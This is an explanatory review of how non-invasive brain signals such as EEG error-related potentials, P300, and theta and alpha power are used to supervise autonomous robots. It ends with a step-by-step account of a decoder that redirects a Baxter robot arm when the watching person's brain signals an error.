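# Supervising Autonomous Robots with Non-Invasive Brain Signals

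## What does it mean to supervise a robot with brain signals?

Supervising a robot with brain signals is a form of human-robot interaction in which a computer detects a person's reactions to the robot through sensors on the head and uses them to stop, correct or slow the robot. The person sends no command. For example, a robot arm on an assembly bench might reach for the wrong bracket. When the worker watching it notices, her brain produces a small change in voltage within about half a second. A cap of electrodes records the change, a program labels it "error seen", and the arm halts before the gripper closes.

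That scene has four components. The person judges what the robot should be doing. The sensor, here an electroencephalography (EEG) cap, records electrical activity through the scalp. The decoder, a trained program, labels each stretch of the recording, and the robot controller turns the label into an action, such as a halt or a request for help. Any of these can fail. The worker may be looking elsewhere, the cap may slip, the decoder may mislabel the signal, or the arm may already have closed on the part.

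### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Engineers call the worker's role supervisory control. The robot acts by itself while a person watches and steps in when needed. In the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition, which the article *Supervisory control* quotes, people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer runs the control loop around the task. In direct control, the person steers every movement. Roy, Drougard and colleagues (2020), in *How Can Physiological Computing Benefit Human-Robot Interaction?*, treat the two as ends of a continuum. A robot's position on it depends on how often the person intervenes, whether control is manual or automatic, and how much the robot can do alone.

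For long stretches, supervising a robot is easier than controlling it, but the tasks that automation leaves to the operator cause problems. In *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017) quote the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who identified two kinds of remaining task, "to monitor" and "to take over". People monitor badly over long periods, which leaves them unready to take over. They lose track of what the system is doing, trust it too much and miss its failures. Researchers call these difficulties the out-of-the-loop problem.

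In Norman Mackworth's classic experiment, which *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* recounts, people watching a simulated radar display for occasional signals detected markedly fewer of them within the first 30 minutes. Much of this decline seems to come from how rare the signals are. Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021), in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, asked people to watch dots travel along marked paths and press a button whenever a dot failed to turn away before a collision. When half of the relevant dots failed to turn, the miss rate fell over the first few blocks and levelled off near 17%. When only 6% failed, it rose from 40% in the first block to as much as 76% in the last. Each block in the 6% condition had just two such dots, so the figure for any single block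 is imprecise, but the gap between the two conditions held from the fourth block onwards.

Waiting also makes people slower to respond. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, had twelve volunteers check the decisions of a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes, with gaps of 8 to 92 seconds between events. Answers were slower after longer gaps but no less accurate. The accuracy figure, about 90%, overstates how well people did because the analysis left out the trials in which they gave no answer, roughly a tenth of the total.

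High reliability makes supervision harder, because operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of failure, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. *Neurotechnology for enhancing human operation of robotic and semi-autonomous systems* (Tyler, Adavikottu and colleagues, 2025) lists further handicaps for remote operators, including delayed video, no direct line of sight, and sensor feeds that are out of sync. A supervisor may therefore wait an hour for a fault and then have a second or two to recognise it, decide what to do and reach for a control. A brain signal could save some of the time spent reaching, since it arises before the hand moves.

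### Passive, active and reactive interfaces

A brain-computer interface measures brain activity and converts it, in nearly real time, into a useful output. The usual classification comes from *Towards Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Zander and Kothe, 2011) and groups interfaces by what the user has to do.

In an active interface, the user sends a command by performing a mental task. The standard example is imagining a movement. Jain, Raveendran and colleagues (2026) explain in *Brain-computer interface* that a rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles per second dominates the brain's movement areas at rest, and that it weakens on the side of the brain opposite a limb when a person moves that limb or imagines moving it. A decoder can translate this drop into a command such as "go right".

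A reactive interface detects which external stimulus the user is attending to. Several targets on a screen flicker at different rates, and the visual areas at the back of the brain respond at the rate of the target the user attends to. If the user attends to a light that flashes 12 times a second, the brain's response repeats 12 times a second too, and the system selects that option.

A passive interface uses brain activity that already occurs during the task, so the user does nothing extra to operate it.

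A supervisor who is checking a robot's work while handling parts has no attention to spare for imagining hand movements, and a panel of flickering targets would draw her eyes away from the robot's arm. *On the Applicability of Brain Reading for Predictive Human-Machine Interfaces in Robotics* identifies mental effort as a main drawback of active and reactive control, though training can reduce it. The paper also objects that when brain signals command a device directly, every misreading reaches the device.

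Passive systems can limit the consequences of misreading a brain signal. *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction* (Alimardani and Hiraki, 2020) describes a set-up for operating a robot through an exoskeleton arm, in which a decoder monitored the operator's brain signals for the P300, a voltage rise about 300 milliseconds after a rare or relevant event. If no P300 followed an important message, the system assumed that the operator had missed the message and repeated it. If the decoder failed to detect a P300 that was present, the only result was an unnecessary repetition. A misreading would have more serious consequences in a system that let passive signals stop an arm, because it could stop the arm by mistake.

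The types overlap. Reactive interfaces depend on responses to outside events, and so does the error-related potential (ErrP), the brief EEG change that follows when a person makes or notices an error. Researchers nevertheless class the ErrP as passive because, as *Errors and Action Monitoring* explains, the brain does not generate it on purpose. The user's intention therefore distinguishes the types better than the presence of an outside event does. It also explains how the P300 can serve both a reactive speller, where the user picks letters by attending to them, and the passive check on missed messages.

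### What the sensors pick up

EEG measures differences in voltage between points on the scalp. *Engineering Neural Interface Materials for Brain–Computer Interfaces* traces these differences to large populations of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. When many of these cells receive input together, their tiny electric fields add up and spread through brain tissue, skull and scalp to the electrodes. Somon and colleagues put the peaks that accompany errors at most at about 15 microvolts (millionths of a volt). Eye or head movements easily disturb a signal this small.

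EEG tracks changes in brain activity from one millisecond to the next, fast enough to catch a reaction while the robot is still moving. Its spatial resolution is poor, around 5 to 9 centimetres according to Burle, Spieser and colleagues (2015) in *Spatial and temporal resolutions of EEG*, mainly because the skull blurs the currents beneath it. Every electrode therefore records a mixture of sources.

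They also show that the blur damages timing, a problem people often overlook when they praise EEG. In a noise-free simulation, they placed two sources in the cortex that peaked 150 milliseconds apart, but the peaks in the scalp recording were only 73 milliseconds apart. A mathematical correction called the surface Laplacian, which estimates the current flowing out under each electrode, restored the gap to 144 milliseconds. According to *Preventing (impulsive) errors*, the same correction improves spatial resolution from 9–10 centimetres to 2–3. A decoder can tolerate a good deal of blur because it only has to recognise a recurring pattern, not locate its source in the brain.

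Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines near-infrared light through the scalp and measures how much comes back. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs the light differently from blood that has released it, so the returning light shows which areas in the outer few centimetres of the brain are working harder. The signal is delayed because blood flow responds slowly to neural activity. The related response that MRI scanners measure peaks three to six seconds after the activity begins. A robot arm that reaches its target in two seconds would finish before such a signal peaked, but the delay hardly matters for a condition that builds up over minutes.

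Reviewers disagree about how well fNIRS locates brain activity. *Functional near-infrared spectroscopy* describes it as far better than EEG at this and markedly more robust to movement, while Jain and colleagues rate both methods "low" for spatial resolution. Much of the disagreement is probably about scale, since their comparison also includes implanted electrodes, which can register a single neuron. These electrodes also offer roughly a hundred times the signal-to-noise ratio of scalp EEG, but they require surgery, which is hard to justify for a healthy person supervising a robot.

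Scalp sensors are "non-invasive" in that nothing enters the body, but wearing a device on the head can still be intrusive. Alimardani and Hiraki count long preparation, individual calibration (recording labelled examples to fit the decoder to one person) and sensitivity to movement among the obstacles to everyday use. Lighter equipment helps, and *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025) tested a 10-channel mobile sensor alongside a standard 24-channel cap on 28 people in a driving simulator. Privacy remains a concern whatever the hardware. *Affective Aspects of Perceived Loss of Control* points out that a passive interface does not depend on the user's awareness of what information passes to the machine. This spares the wearer effort, but she may disclose things she never chose to.

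### Scoring the decoder

Each robot action has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the action was right and whether the decoder flagged it. The counts below are invented for illustration and assume 1,000 actions, 50 of them wrong.

| | Decoder flags an error | Decoder flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot wrong (50)** | Correct stop: 40 | Missed error: 10 |
| **Robot right (950)** | False stop: 95 | Robot carries on: 855 |

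Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the decoder flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of correct actions that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. The robot therefore stops 135 times, and 95 of those stops, about 70%, are false alarms. When errors are this rare, even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false stops than correct ones.

Accuracy alone does not show this. The decoder in the table is right 89.5% of the time, but a decoder that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time. Any accuracy figure therefore needs its chance level beside it, which is the score that guessing would reach (50% for two equally common classes).

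Most decoders produce a score, and the designer sets the threshold above which the robot stops. A higher threshold gives fewer false stops but more missed errors. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct action, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Performance above chance can still be poor. Ficarella and colleagues used eye movements, not EEG, to predict whether a volunteer would respond slowly or quickly. Their classifier's best accuracy was 56% against a chance level of 50%, with AUC values between 0.54 and 0.58. The result was statistically solid but far too weak to justify stopping a machine on any one occasion.

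It also matters whether the loop is closed, meaning that the decoded signal changes the robot's behaviour while the person is still watching. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) trained a decoder on existing EEG recordings of 12 people who had observed a robot's errors, then used the decoder and recordings to simulate live feedback for training a robot's control program. Simulation makes a learning method easier to test, but it leaves out the person's reaction to the correction. In live experiments that Alimardani and Hiraki review, some observers produced a further error signal when the robot misread the original one, which gives the system a chance to reverse a mistaken correction.

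### Noticing an error and being fit to notice one

These signals have two main uses, error detection and state estimation. Error detection means inferring whether the person has just seen the robot do something wrong. It concerns a single event, and the robot must act on the result at once. State estimation means inferring whether the person is overloaded, tired, bored, or attentive. It relies on a longer recording, and the natural response is to change how the person and machine divide the work, which is known as adaptive automation.

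State estimation has the longer history in automation. *Analyzing Passive BCI Signals to Control Adaptive Automation Devices* describes the first brain-based system of this kind, by Pope and colleagues, which passed a tracking task between person and machine based on an engagement index computed from brain activity. Later work applied the idea to robot operators. In *Automated Task Load Detection with Electroencephalography*, Zander et al. (2017) tried to detect a surgeon's task load during robotic surgery, so that a system could offer support at critical moments or warn colleagues not to interrupt. Roy and colleagues give the main argument for measuring physiology, which is that performance can stay level while the effort behind it changes, so an operator close to the limit may look fine until she fails.

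Error detection has had more attention with physical robots. Alimardani and Hiraki found ten studies up to 2020 that used or attempted passive EEG decoding during interaction with a real robot, and six of them decoded error-related potentials. Part of the appeal must be that an error signal suggests a remedy. If the robot's controller detects that the robot just did something wrong, it can stop or try the alternative, but if it detects that the operator is tired, it is unclear what the robot should do. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* identifies deciding how to respond as the harder problem in air traffic control, where closed-loop monitoring of controllers' vigilance remains largely absent.

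Error detection has two limits that a better decoder cannot remove. The signal arises only after the error, as *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) observes, and only if the person notices the error. A supervisor whose mind has wandered produces no error signal when the arm takes the wrong bracket, so the robot cannot distinguish her inattention from approval. The controller could use an estimate of her mental state to set how much weight it gives to the absence of a signal. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues found some support for this idea when they used brain recordings to predict people's errors more than a second before they happened. Their method was magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields with an elaborate fixed installation, so the finding still needs to be reproduced with a device that a supervisor could wear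 at a bench.

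## Which brain signals show that a supervisor has seen a mistake or is overloaded?

When someone presses the wrong key in a fast reaction task, the voltage over the front and centre of the scalp dips within about a tenth of a second. This dip, the error-related negativity, is the first main part of the error-related potential (ErrP). *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) places its peak about 80 milliseconds after the mistake. A larger positive wave, the error positivity, follows over the centre and back of the head, between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the mistake. A person who watches a robot make a mistake produces a similar sequence, usually later.

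Overload, tiredness and wandering attention change the strength of the brain's rhythms over seconds or minutes and reduce its response to events. These changes are harder to interpret than an ErrP because several mental states produce them.

### The parts of the error signal

The late positive wave seems to depend on the person's awareness of the error, so it might help show whether a robot's supervisor has noticed a mistake. However, Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, caution that its function remains unclear and that it is missing from some error trials. It also resembles the P300, and the two may share an origin.

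To bring out these peaks, researchers average the brain's responses to many errors and subtract its average response to many correct actions. This removes whatever the two averages share, such as the response to seeing an arm move, but some of the remaining peaks may not come from error processing. Engineers mostly accept this because a decoder only has to distinguish errors from correct actions.

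After the error, the brain's theta activity (4 to 8 cycles per second) also rises, and its beta activity (12 to 30 cycles per second) then falls. Averaging the waveforms hides part of the theta rise, because waves that start at slightly different moments cancel one another. Averaging their power, which is the strength of the rhythm regardless of its timing, avoids this problem. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) cites work on manual errors in which this loosely timed theta grew more than the precisely timed part. Theta power may therefore help when nobody can say exactly when a robot's movement became a mistake.

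Brain scans, recordings from inside the skull and source estimates from scalp data all point to the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of each hemisphere's inner surface, as the source of the error signal. The agreement between methods matters because scalp EEG alone locates activity poorly. Researchers disagree about what the region is doing when the signal occurs. One theory holds that the signal arises when an outcome differs from what the person expected. Others attribute it to a conflict between competing responses or to a mismatch between the intended and actual action.

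The timing depends on how the person learns of the error. The figures below come from experiments that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues compiled.

| Situation | Time zero | Reported peaks (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Making a fast mistake oneself | Own key press | Negative 80, positive 200–500 |
| Learning from feedback that one's choice was wrong | Feedback appears | Negative 230–330 |
| Giving a command that a cursor disobeys | Cursor moves | Positive 200, negative 250, positive 320, negative 450 |
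| Watching another person make a mistake | That person's key press | Negative 252 |
| Watching a cursor move the wrong way | Cursor moves | Positive 200, negative 260, positive 330 |
| Watching a robot move the wrong way | Robot moves | Positive 300, negative 400 |

The brain responds sooner to one's own error than to someone else's, presumably because it can compare the movement it intended with the one it has just begun, while a watcher has to see the event and interpret it. *Beyond passive observation* puts the positive wave after another person's motor error near 600 milliseconds and describes both peaks seen when watching others' errors as smaller than those for one's own. Somon and colleagues found that most studies of people monitoring an automated system reported at least one of the two peaks seen when watching other people, at similar times and places on the scalp.

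These studies reveal no fixed waveform. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues tried to match peaks to types of error but gave up because even similar tasks produced different peaks. The signals are more consistent within a single group of people. In an experiment that Chavarriaga and colleagues describe, six volunteers monitored a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real one. The peaks arrived at different times in the three tasks, but their height and general shape did not differ significantly.

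### From reaction-time tasks to robots

The first evidence came in 1968, when the Soviet neurophysiologist Natalia Bekhtereva and her colleague Gretchin used electrodes inside the brain and reported activity that they attributed to an error detector. Most later research builds on work from around 1990, when Michael Falkenstein's group in Dortmund and William Gehring's group in Michigan independently found the early negative peak in scalp recordings. Both groups used tasks in which people respond quickly and often make mistakes. In the flanker task, for example, a row of letters such as HHSHH appears briefly, and the person must press the key for the middle letter and ignore the others.

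Miltner and colleagues then found a negative peak even when people learned of their mistake only after acting. Their volunteers tried to press a button exactly one second after a cue, and the peak followed feedback that they had missed. Van Schie and colleagues later used a modified flanker task and found a comparable peak in people who only watched someone else make an error.

Research on brain responses to machine errors began with brain-computer interfaces. Chavarriaga and colleagues credit the first report to Schalk and colleagues, who recorded error signals from four people when a cursor they controlled with their brain signals ended up in the wrong place. Pierre Ferrez and José del R. Millán (2005) separated the interface's errors from the person's. Three volunteers moved a cursor with a keyboard, and in 20% of trials the cursor went the opposite way even though the person had pressed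 the right key. In a later experiment with five people, Ferrez and Millán classified single responses as "error" or "correct" with about 80% accuracy.

Iturrate and colleagues (2010) had two people choose a target in their heads and watch a simulated robot move among five positions, without giving it any commands. A learning algorithm used their decoded ErrPs as rewards and penalties, and approached the best behaviour in 92% of cases for one person and 75% for the other. Two people are too few to establish how common such performance is, but the experiment showed that a robot can obtain a usable judgement from a supervisor who only watches.

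These experiments suggested that the ErrP might just be a response to rare events. Ferrez and Millán therefore tested an error rate of 50%, and Chavarriaga and Millán tested one of 40%. The signal kept its shape but was smaller, so rarity evidently affects its size but does not explain why it occurs. In most of the robot studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, the experimenters programmed errors into 20 to 35% of trials. A good industrial robot makes errors far less often, so the signal should be larger when a supervisor notices one, but she is also less likely to be paying attention.

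Eye movements can be mistaken for brain signals, because a person's gaze follows a moving cursor or robot arm and the eyes produce their own voltages. If every error moves to the left and every correct action to the right, a decoder can use eye movements alone to tell them apart. Careful experimenters therefore balance the directions across errors and correct actions. Chavarriaga and colleagues conclude that eye movements have had little influence on the signals used for decoding, but they recommend checking for them in every study with moving objects.

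### What an error signal leaves out

In most systems, an ErrP is classified only as "error" or "no error". When a robot chooses between two bins, an "error" result is enough to identify the right one, but with five bins it rules out only one. The signal also doesn't show whether the robot chose the wrong bracket or gripped the right one badly, and these mistakes need different corrections.

Some studies have distinguished between sizes or kinds of error. Iturrate and colleagues' 2010 system gave a larger penalty for large errors than for small ones. *Brain computer interface to distinguish between self and other related errors* (Dimova-Edeleva, Ehrlich and Cheng, 2022) cites a study in which ErrPs separated a simulated robot that moved away from its target from one that reached the target and carried on past it. Both results come from tasks with a few known kinds of error. The height of a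 peak would be a risky general measure of an error's seriousness, because it also depends on how rare errors are and how engaged the person is. Dimova-Edeleva and colleagues also cite evidence that unexpected events may not produce an ErrP when they do not prevent the person from completing the task. A scratched panel might therefore produce no ErrP if the worker's only goal is to finish assembly.

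Conversely, a correct action can be surprising. Achanccaray and colleagues describe an experiment in which people moved the end of a robot arm through its workspace, including positions where the arm's geometry restricts its motion. The robot's strategies for avoiding these positions produced detectable ErrPs, which were weaker for the strategy that participants preferred and found more predictable. A robot that treated every such response as a penalty would learn to act predictably, which is not always the same as acting correctly.

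### Whose mistake was it?

When a worker and a robot share a task, the robot needs to detect whether the worker attributes an error to it. Dimova-Edeleva and colleagues recorded brain signals from 11 people, and analysed data from 10, as they took turns with a computer program to move an object along a marked path on a grid. The object went the wrong way on about 23% of the roughly 2,300 moves per person. In some cases, the person pressed a key and the object moved in a different direction, which the researchers counted as a self-related error. In others, the program was in control and moved the object off the path while the person watched.

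The self-related errors produced larger peaks at the crown of the head. A classifier told the two sources of error apart with an average score of 72.64% when the researchers selected the best electrodes for each person, and 65.49% when they used the same 17 electrodes for everyone. The chance level was 58.53%, and two of the ten people scored below it with the shared set. The higher average is probably too high, because it uses whatever number of electrodes gave each person the best score.

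The label "self-related" also overstates what the experiment tested, because the participants had pressed the correct key and made no mistake of their own. They always knew who was in control, and so did the software. The participants had also just acted in one condition and only watched in the other, and Chavarriaga and colleagues note that ErrPs tend to be smaller when people monitor a device than when they control it. The classifier may therefore have detected that difference rather than a judgement about blame. More practically, a decoder trained on one kind of error still recognised the other. Training on disobeyed key presses gave 80.66% sensitivity for new errors of that kind and 70.68% for the program's errors. A supervisor would normally be watching, and would therefore produce the weaker signal.

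A mishap that either partner could have caused is a harder case. *Coordinating With a Robot Partner Affects Neural Processing Related to Action Monitoring* (Czeszumski, Gert and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which two partners held opposite ends of a frame with a tablet in it and tilted it to guide a virtual ball around a circular track. Each participant worked with either another person or a two-armed industrial robot. Every four seconds on average, the software knocked the ball outwards. Nobody told the participants about these knocks, so they could have taken them for their own error or their partner's.

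Twelve people's recordings passed the quality checks. Their EEG responses were stronger with the robot than with a human partner in two periods, 230 to 270 and 515 to 605 milliseconds after the knock, and the largest difference was 2.8 microvolts. The ball also moved more slowly with the robot, at 159 degrees per second compared with 265, and stayed closer to the track. The difference in EEG responses remained after the researchers adjusted for the ball's speed and position.

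Stronger responses to robots would help a decoder, but the study was exploratory. It tested six pairs and did not predict where or when a difference would appear. It also used one robot, which did not adapt to its partner. Neither partner caused the knocks, so the study shows that the partner affects how people process a disturbance, but not whether the signal can identify who caused it.

### Theta and alpha power as signs of workload

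Workload has no single moment of onset, so researchers measure it by the power of ongoing brain rhythms. As a task becomes more demanding, theta power tends to rise over the front of the head and alpha power (8 to 12 cycles per second) tends to fall over the back. Roy and colleagues describe a common index that divides theta power at a frontal electrode by alpha power at a parietal one, so it rises when either change occurs.

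Measuring the power of a rhythm reliably takes several cycles. At four cycles per second, a two-second stretch of EEG contains eight cycles. *An EEG-based mental workload estimator trained on working memory task* (Ke, Qi and colleagues, 2014) used two-second stretches from 17 students. A system can thus produce a new estimate every two seconds, but each estimate is noisy, so a controller should wait for several similar ones before changing anything.

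Ke and colleagues tested whether a workload estimator trained on one task works on another. They trained it on the n-back, in which a person compares each new letter or location with the one shown a set number of steps earlier, and a larger number makes the task harder. They tested it on a computer simulation with several subtasks at once. Within either task, the estimates followed the difficulty level well, with average correlations of at least 0.675 on data held back for testing. Across tasks, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero when the estimator used all 210 measurements (seven frequency bands at 30 electrodes). Using only the measurements that carried over best raised it to 0.598.

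To get that improvement, the researchers needed recordings from the second task labelled by difficulty. A factory would likewise need labelled examples from the actual job. Ke and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which classifiers averaged 87.1% within a task and 44.8% across tasks, with chance at 50%. A workload decoder's high score on a memory test is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform beside a robot.

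Workload is hard to measure partly because other things affect the same rhythms. Alpha varies with general arousal, and the movement rhythm in the same frequency range weakens whenever a worker handles parts. Theta rises briefly after an error. Fatigue and the time of day shift the EEG over a session, so a difference between an easy morning and a hard afternoon could be due to the hour rather than the workload.

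### P300 size as a sign of spare capacity

The P300 is a more direct test of whether a person has attention to spare. The idea is that mental resources are limited, so when the main task uses most of them, less remains for an alarm or a message, and the brain's response to it shrinks. Roy and colleagues place the wave roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds after the event and describe it as largest towards the back of the head. They also report that pilots under heavy visual load can fail to hear an alarm, and that both the P300 and an earlier negative wave at about 100 milliseconds are smaller for sounds that people do not consciously perceive.

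A single P300 can be read within a second of the event, so it is suited to checking whether a supervisor registered a warning. Measuring spare capacity takes longer because ongoing brain activity is as large as a single response or larger, so researchers usually average many responses before comparing their heights. A system that waited for natural alarms might need hours to collect enough. It could add harmless tones to the task as probes, but these would take up some of the attention they were meant to measure.

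A small P300 also has several possible causes. High workload, fatigue and mind wandering all reduce it, and so does making the event that evokes it more common. Chavarriaga and colleagues warn that a person who loses interest because an interface works badly may give weaker P300s and ErrPs, which would make the interface work even worse.

### Fatigue and wandering attention

Mental fatigue develops during long tasks that require concentration. Mind wandering occurs in episodes, when a person's thoughts compete with the task for a while before she returns to it. These episodes become more likely over time, but the increase is not steady. Roy and colleagues expect them to be more of a problem in supervisory control than in direct control, noting that people who monitor drones are often bored.

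Their summary of the literature gives the following directions of change.

| State | Theta power | Alpha power | P300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High workload | Rises, at the front | Falls, at the back | Shrinks |
| Mental fatigue | Rises | Rises | Shrinks |
| Mind wandering | Rises | Falls | Shrinks |

Alpha distinguishes fatigue from the other two states, but nothing in the table distinguishes an overloaded supervisor from one whose mind is wandering. The difference matters because an overloaded supervisor needs less work, while one whose mind is wandering may need more. A simple theta-to-alpha ratio would rise in both cases. The error signal does not reliably distinguish them either, since both high workload and boredom have weakened it in experiments with robots. A decoder might still use differences in scalp location or in other frequency bands.

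The speed of the change also helps somewhat in distinguishing fatigue from a brief lapse. Fatigue builds up over a long stretch of work, so a system can average the signal over many minutes and compare the result with the person's recordings from the start of the shift. That averaging would hide a brief lapse. Detecting one requires a shorter window, which leaves less data for telling the lapse from ordinary fluctuation.

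Heart activity may distinguish overload from drifting attention better than scalp recordings do. Roy and colleagues report that heart rate rises and its beat-to-beat variability falls as workload increases, while the opposite happens as people disengage over time. A chest electrode could therefore help to tell the two states apart in someone sitting at a console, but physical effort would also raise the heart rate of a worker who is lifting parts.

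## How is an error signal recognised in one second of EEG?

Researchers can average many responses to make an error-related potential (ErrP) easier to see, but a robot's controller has only one response, which ongoing brain activity partly hides. Detection therefore depends on which features of a short recording the decoder has learned to associate with errors.

*Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system that recognised error signals in EEG fast enough to redirect a robot mid-task. The team, from Boston University and MIT, used Baxter, a two-armed robot made by Rethink Robotics. The system's accuracy was modest, but the paper explains each step from electrode to decision, and later decoders have to solve the same problems.

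### A choice between two targets

Each volunteer sat half a metre from Baxter and looked at a point between two lights. Both lights flashed, and then one marked the correct target. Baxter picked a target at random and moved its arm sideways towards it, while the volunteer silently judged the choice. If the decoder detected an ErrP, the arm switched to the other target before reaching forward; otherwise it continued to the target it had picked.

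Only one of the twelve participants had used an EEG system before, and the researchers did not train participants or screen them for strong signals. Seven watched an open-loop version, in which their brain signals had no effect on the robot, and the researchers used their EEG recordings to design the decoder. The other five took part in the closed-loop version, in which Baxter's first choice was correct 70% of the time. The researchers excluded one of the five, who had been in a meditative state, so the closed-loop results come from four people.

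Each block contained 50 trials and lasted nine minutes. In the first closed-loop block, which supplied the training examples, the controller decided at random whether to redirect the arm. The volunteers then went straight on to correcting the robot, and the researchers retrained the decoder after each block.

### From arm movement to yes or no

The peaks of an ErrP are brief, so the decoder needs the exact time the arm began to move. The team fixed a push-button switch to the underside of the arm, where the table held the button down until the arm lifted. The button's release sent a signal by wire directly to the EEG system, which gave a more reliable starting time than a software message would have.

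From that moment, the system stored 800 milliseconds of EEG from 48 electrodes. At 256 samples per second, this gives almost 10,000 numbers per trial, far too many to learn from with only 50 examples. The next steps clean the recording and reduce the amount of data.

A filter kept frequencies between 1 and 80 cycles per second, which removed slow drifts and very fast noise. To avoid the slight delay that filters usually cause, it also used samples from later in the recording, which were available because the system had already stored the whole window. The system then subtracted the average of all 48 channels from each channel to remove shared noise. Finally, it kept only the nine electrodes over the centre of the head, where the ErrP is strongest and blinks and muscle activity interfere less.

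The decoder also needed examples to compare a new trial with, so the team averaged the training responses to correct choices and, separately, to wrong ones. They passed both averages through xDAWN, a spatial filter that combines electrodes into new channels in which the response to an event stands out from the background. For example, if two neighbouring electrodes pick up the same noise but only one picks up the ErrP, subtracting one from the other removes the noise and leaves the ErrP. The team used five such combinations, so each average became a template with five rows.

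For each new trial, the system stacked the nine electrode recordings and the two templates into a table of 19 rows. It calculated the covariance of every pair of rows, which measures how strongly two waveforms rise and fall together. An electrode whose recording follows the error template has a high covariance with it. Without the templates, the covariances would carry no information about timing, because shuffling the time points identically in every row would not change them.

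The covariances fill a 19-by-19 matrix with 361 entries, but many are duplicates, since the covariance of row 3 with row 7 is the same as that of row 7 with row 3. Removing the duplicates leaves 190 features, made up of 19 diagonal entries, which measure how much each row varies, and 171 covariances between different rows. Of the 190, 45 involve only electrodes, 90 relate electrodes to templates, and 55 involve only templates.

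The variances in a covariance matrix cannot be negative, and its entries limit one another. Matrices that meet these constraints form a curved space, where straight-line distances can be misleading. The system therefore mapped each matrix onto a flat "tangent space" that touches the curved one at a reference point, much as a street map flattens a small part of the Earth. A simple linear method could then handle the 190 numbers.

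Nine more features, one per electrode, compared the shape of the trial's signal with average responses. Each feature was the trial's correlation with the average error response minus its correlation with the average correct response.

The decoder multiplied each of the 199 features by a weight and added up the results to get a score. With 199 weights and 50 training trials, ordinary regression could fit the training data perfectly by fitting the noise. The team used a variant called an elastic net, which penalises large weights and so limits how much noise the decoder fits. The calculation took 10 to 30 milliseconds, so Baxter received the result a little over 0.8 seconds after the arm began to move.

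The decoder reported an error when the score passed a threshold. The team chose the threshold with the lowest cost, which they defined as:

Cost = √(0.7(1 − sensitivity)² + 0.3(1 − specificity)²)

A perfect decoder has a cost of 0. Missed errors weigh more than false detections because, as the researchers point out, an undetected mistake could injure someone. A threshold that gives 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity has a cost of 0.28, while one that gives 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a cost of 0.35, so the formula favours the first. It also favours frequent detections when the decoder is weak. A decoder that guessed at random would have its lowest cost when it flagged 70% of all actions. Because the formula uses rates, it does not account for how rarely a good robot makes mistakes, which largely determines what share of its stops are false.

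### The second error signal

Volunteers often produced another ErrP when Baxter acted against their judgement. This happened when the decoder detected a nonexistent error and the arm abandoned the correct target, or when the decoder missed a real error and the arm carried on to the wrong one. The table gives the accuracy for the first and second signals. All the figures come from offline analysis, in which the researchers trained and tested decoders on stored recordings.

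| Signal | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| First signal, closed-loop sessions | 64.2% | 56.5% |
| First signal, open-loop sessions | 65.1% | 58.9% |
| Second signal, both cases together | 74.0% | 58.2% |
| Second signal, robot kept a wrong choice | 83.5% | 73.2% |
| Second signal, robot abandoned a correct choice | 86.5% | 58.4% |

The offline decoder thus detected the first signal with an accuracy less than eight percentage points above chance and an AUC of about 0.65, even though it could use all of a person's trials, about 190 on average. Live detection did worse, and Salazar-Gomez and colleagues explain that the live decoder could learn only from earlier blocks. They report only AUC scores for live detection, not accuracy. They analysed the second signal after the sessions, so Baxter never used it to reverse a mistake.

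On average, the second signal was about twice as large as the first, and its shape varied less between people when the robot abandoned a correct choice. The researchers attribute the signal's strength to the volunteers' involvement. They knew the robot was supposed to follow their judgement, so they had a definite expectation that it could violate, whereas Baxter's first choice was random.

Visual changes may also have helped the decoder. Whenever the system detected an error, the arm changed direction and the face on Baxter's screen turned from neutral to embarrassed. If the researchers compared these trials with ones in which the arm carried on, the decoder could have picked up responses to the change of direction or the new face. The 74.0% for both cases together is less open to this objection, because the robot disobeyed by switching in some trials and by carrying on in others. That figure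 is still almost 16 points above chance, twice the margin for the first signal.

### Neural networks and other people's data

Salazar-Gomez and colleagues fixed the frequency band and the electrodes before training, but a neural network can learn both from examples. EEGNet, a small network used in several recent ErrP studies, first slides short filters along the recording to learn which frequencies are informative. It then learns a weight for each electrode, much as xDAWN does. Training adjusts the filters and weights together to reduce misclassifications.

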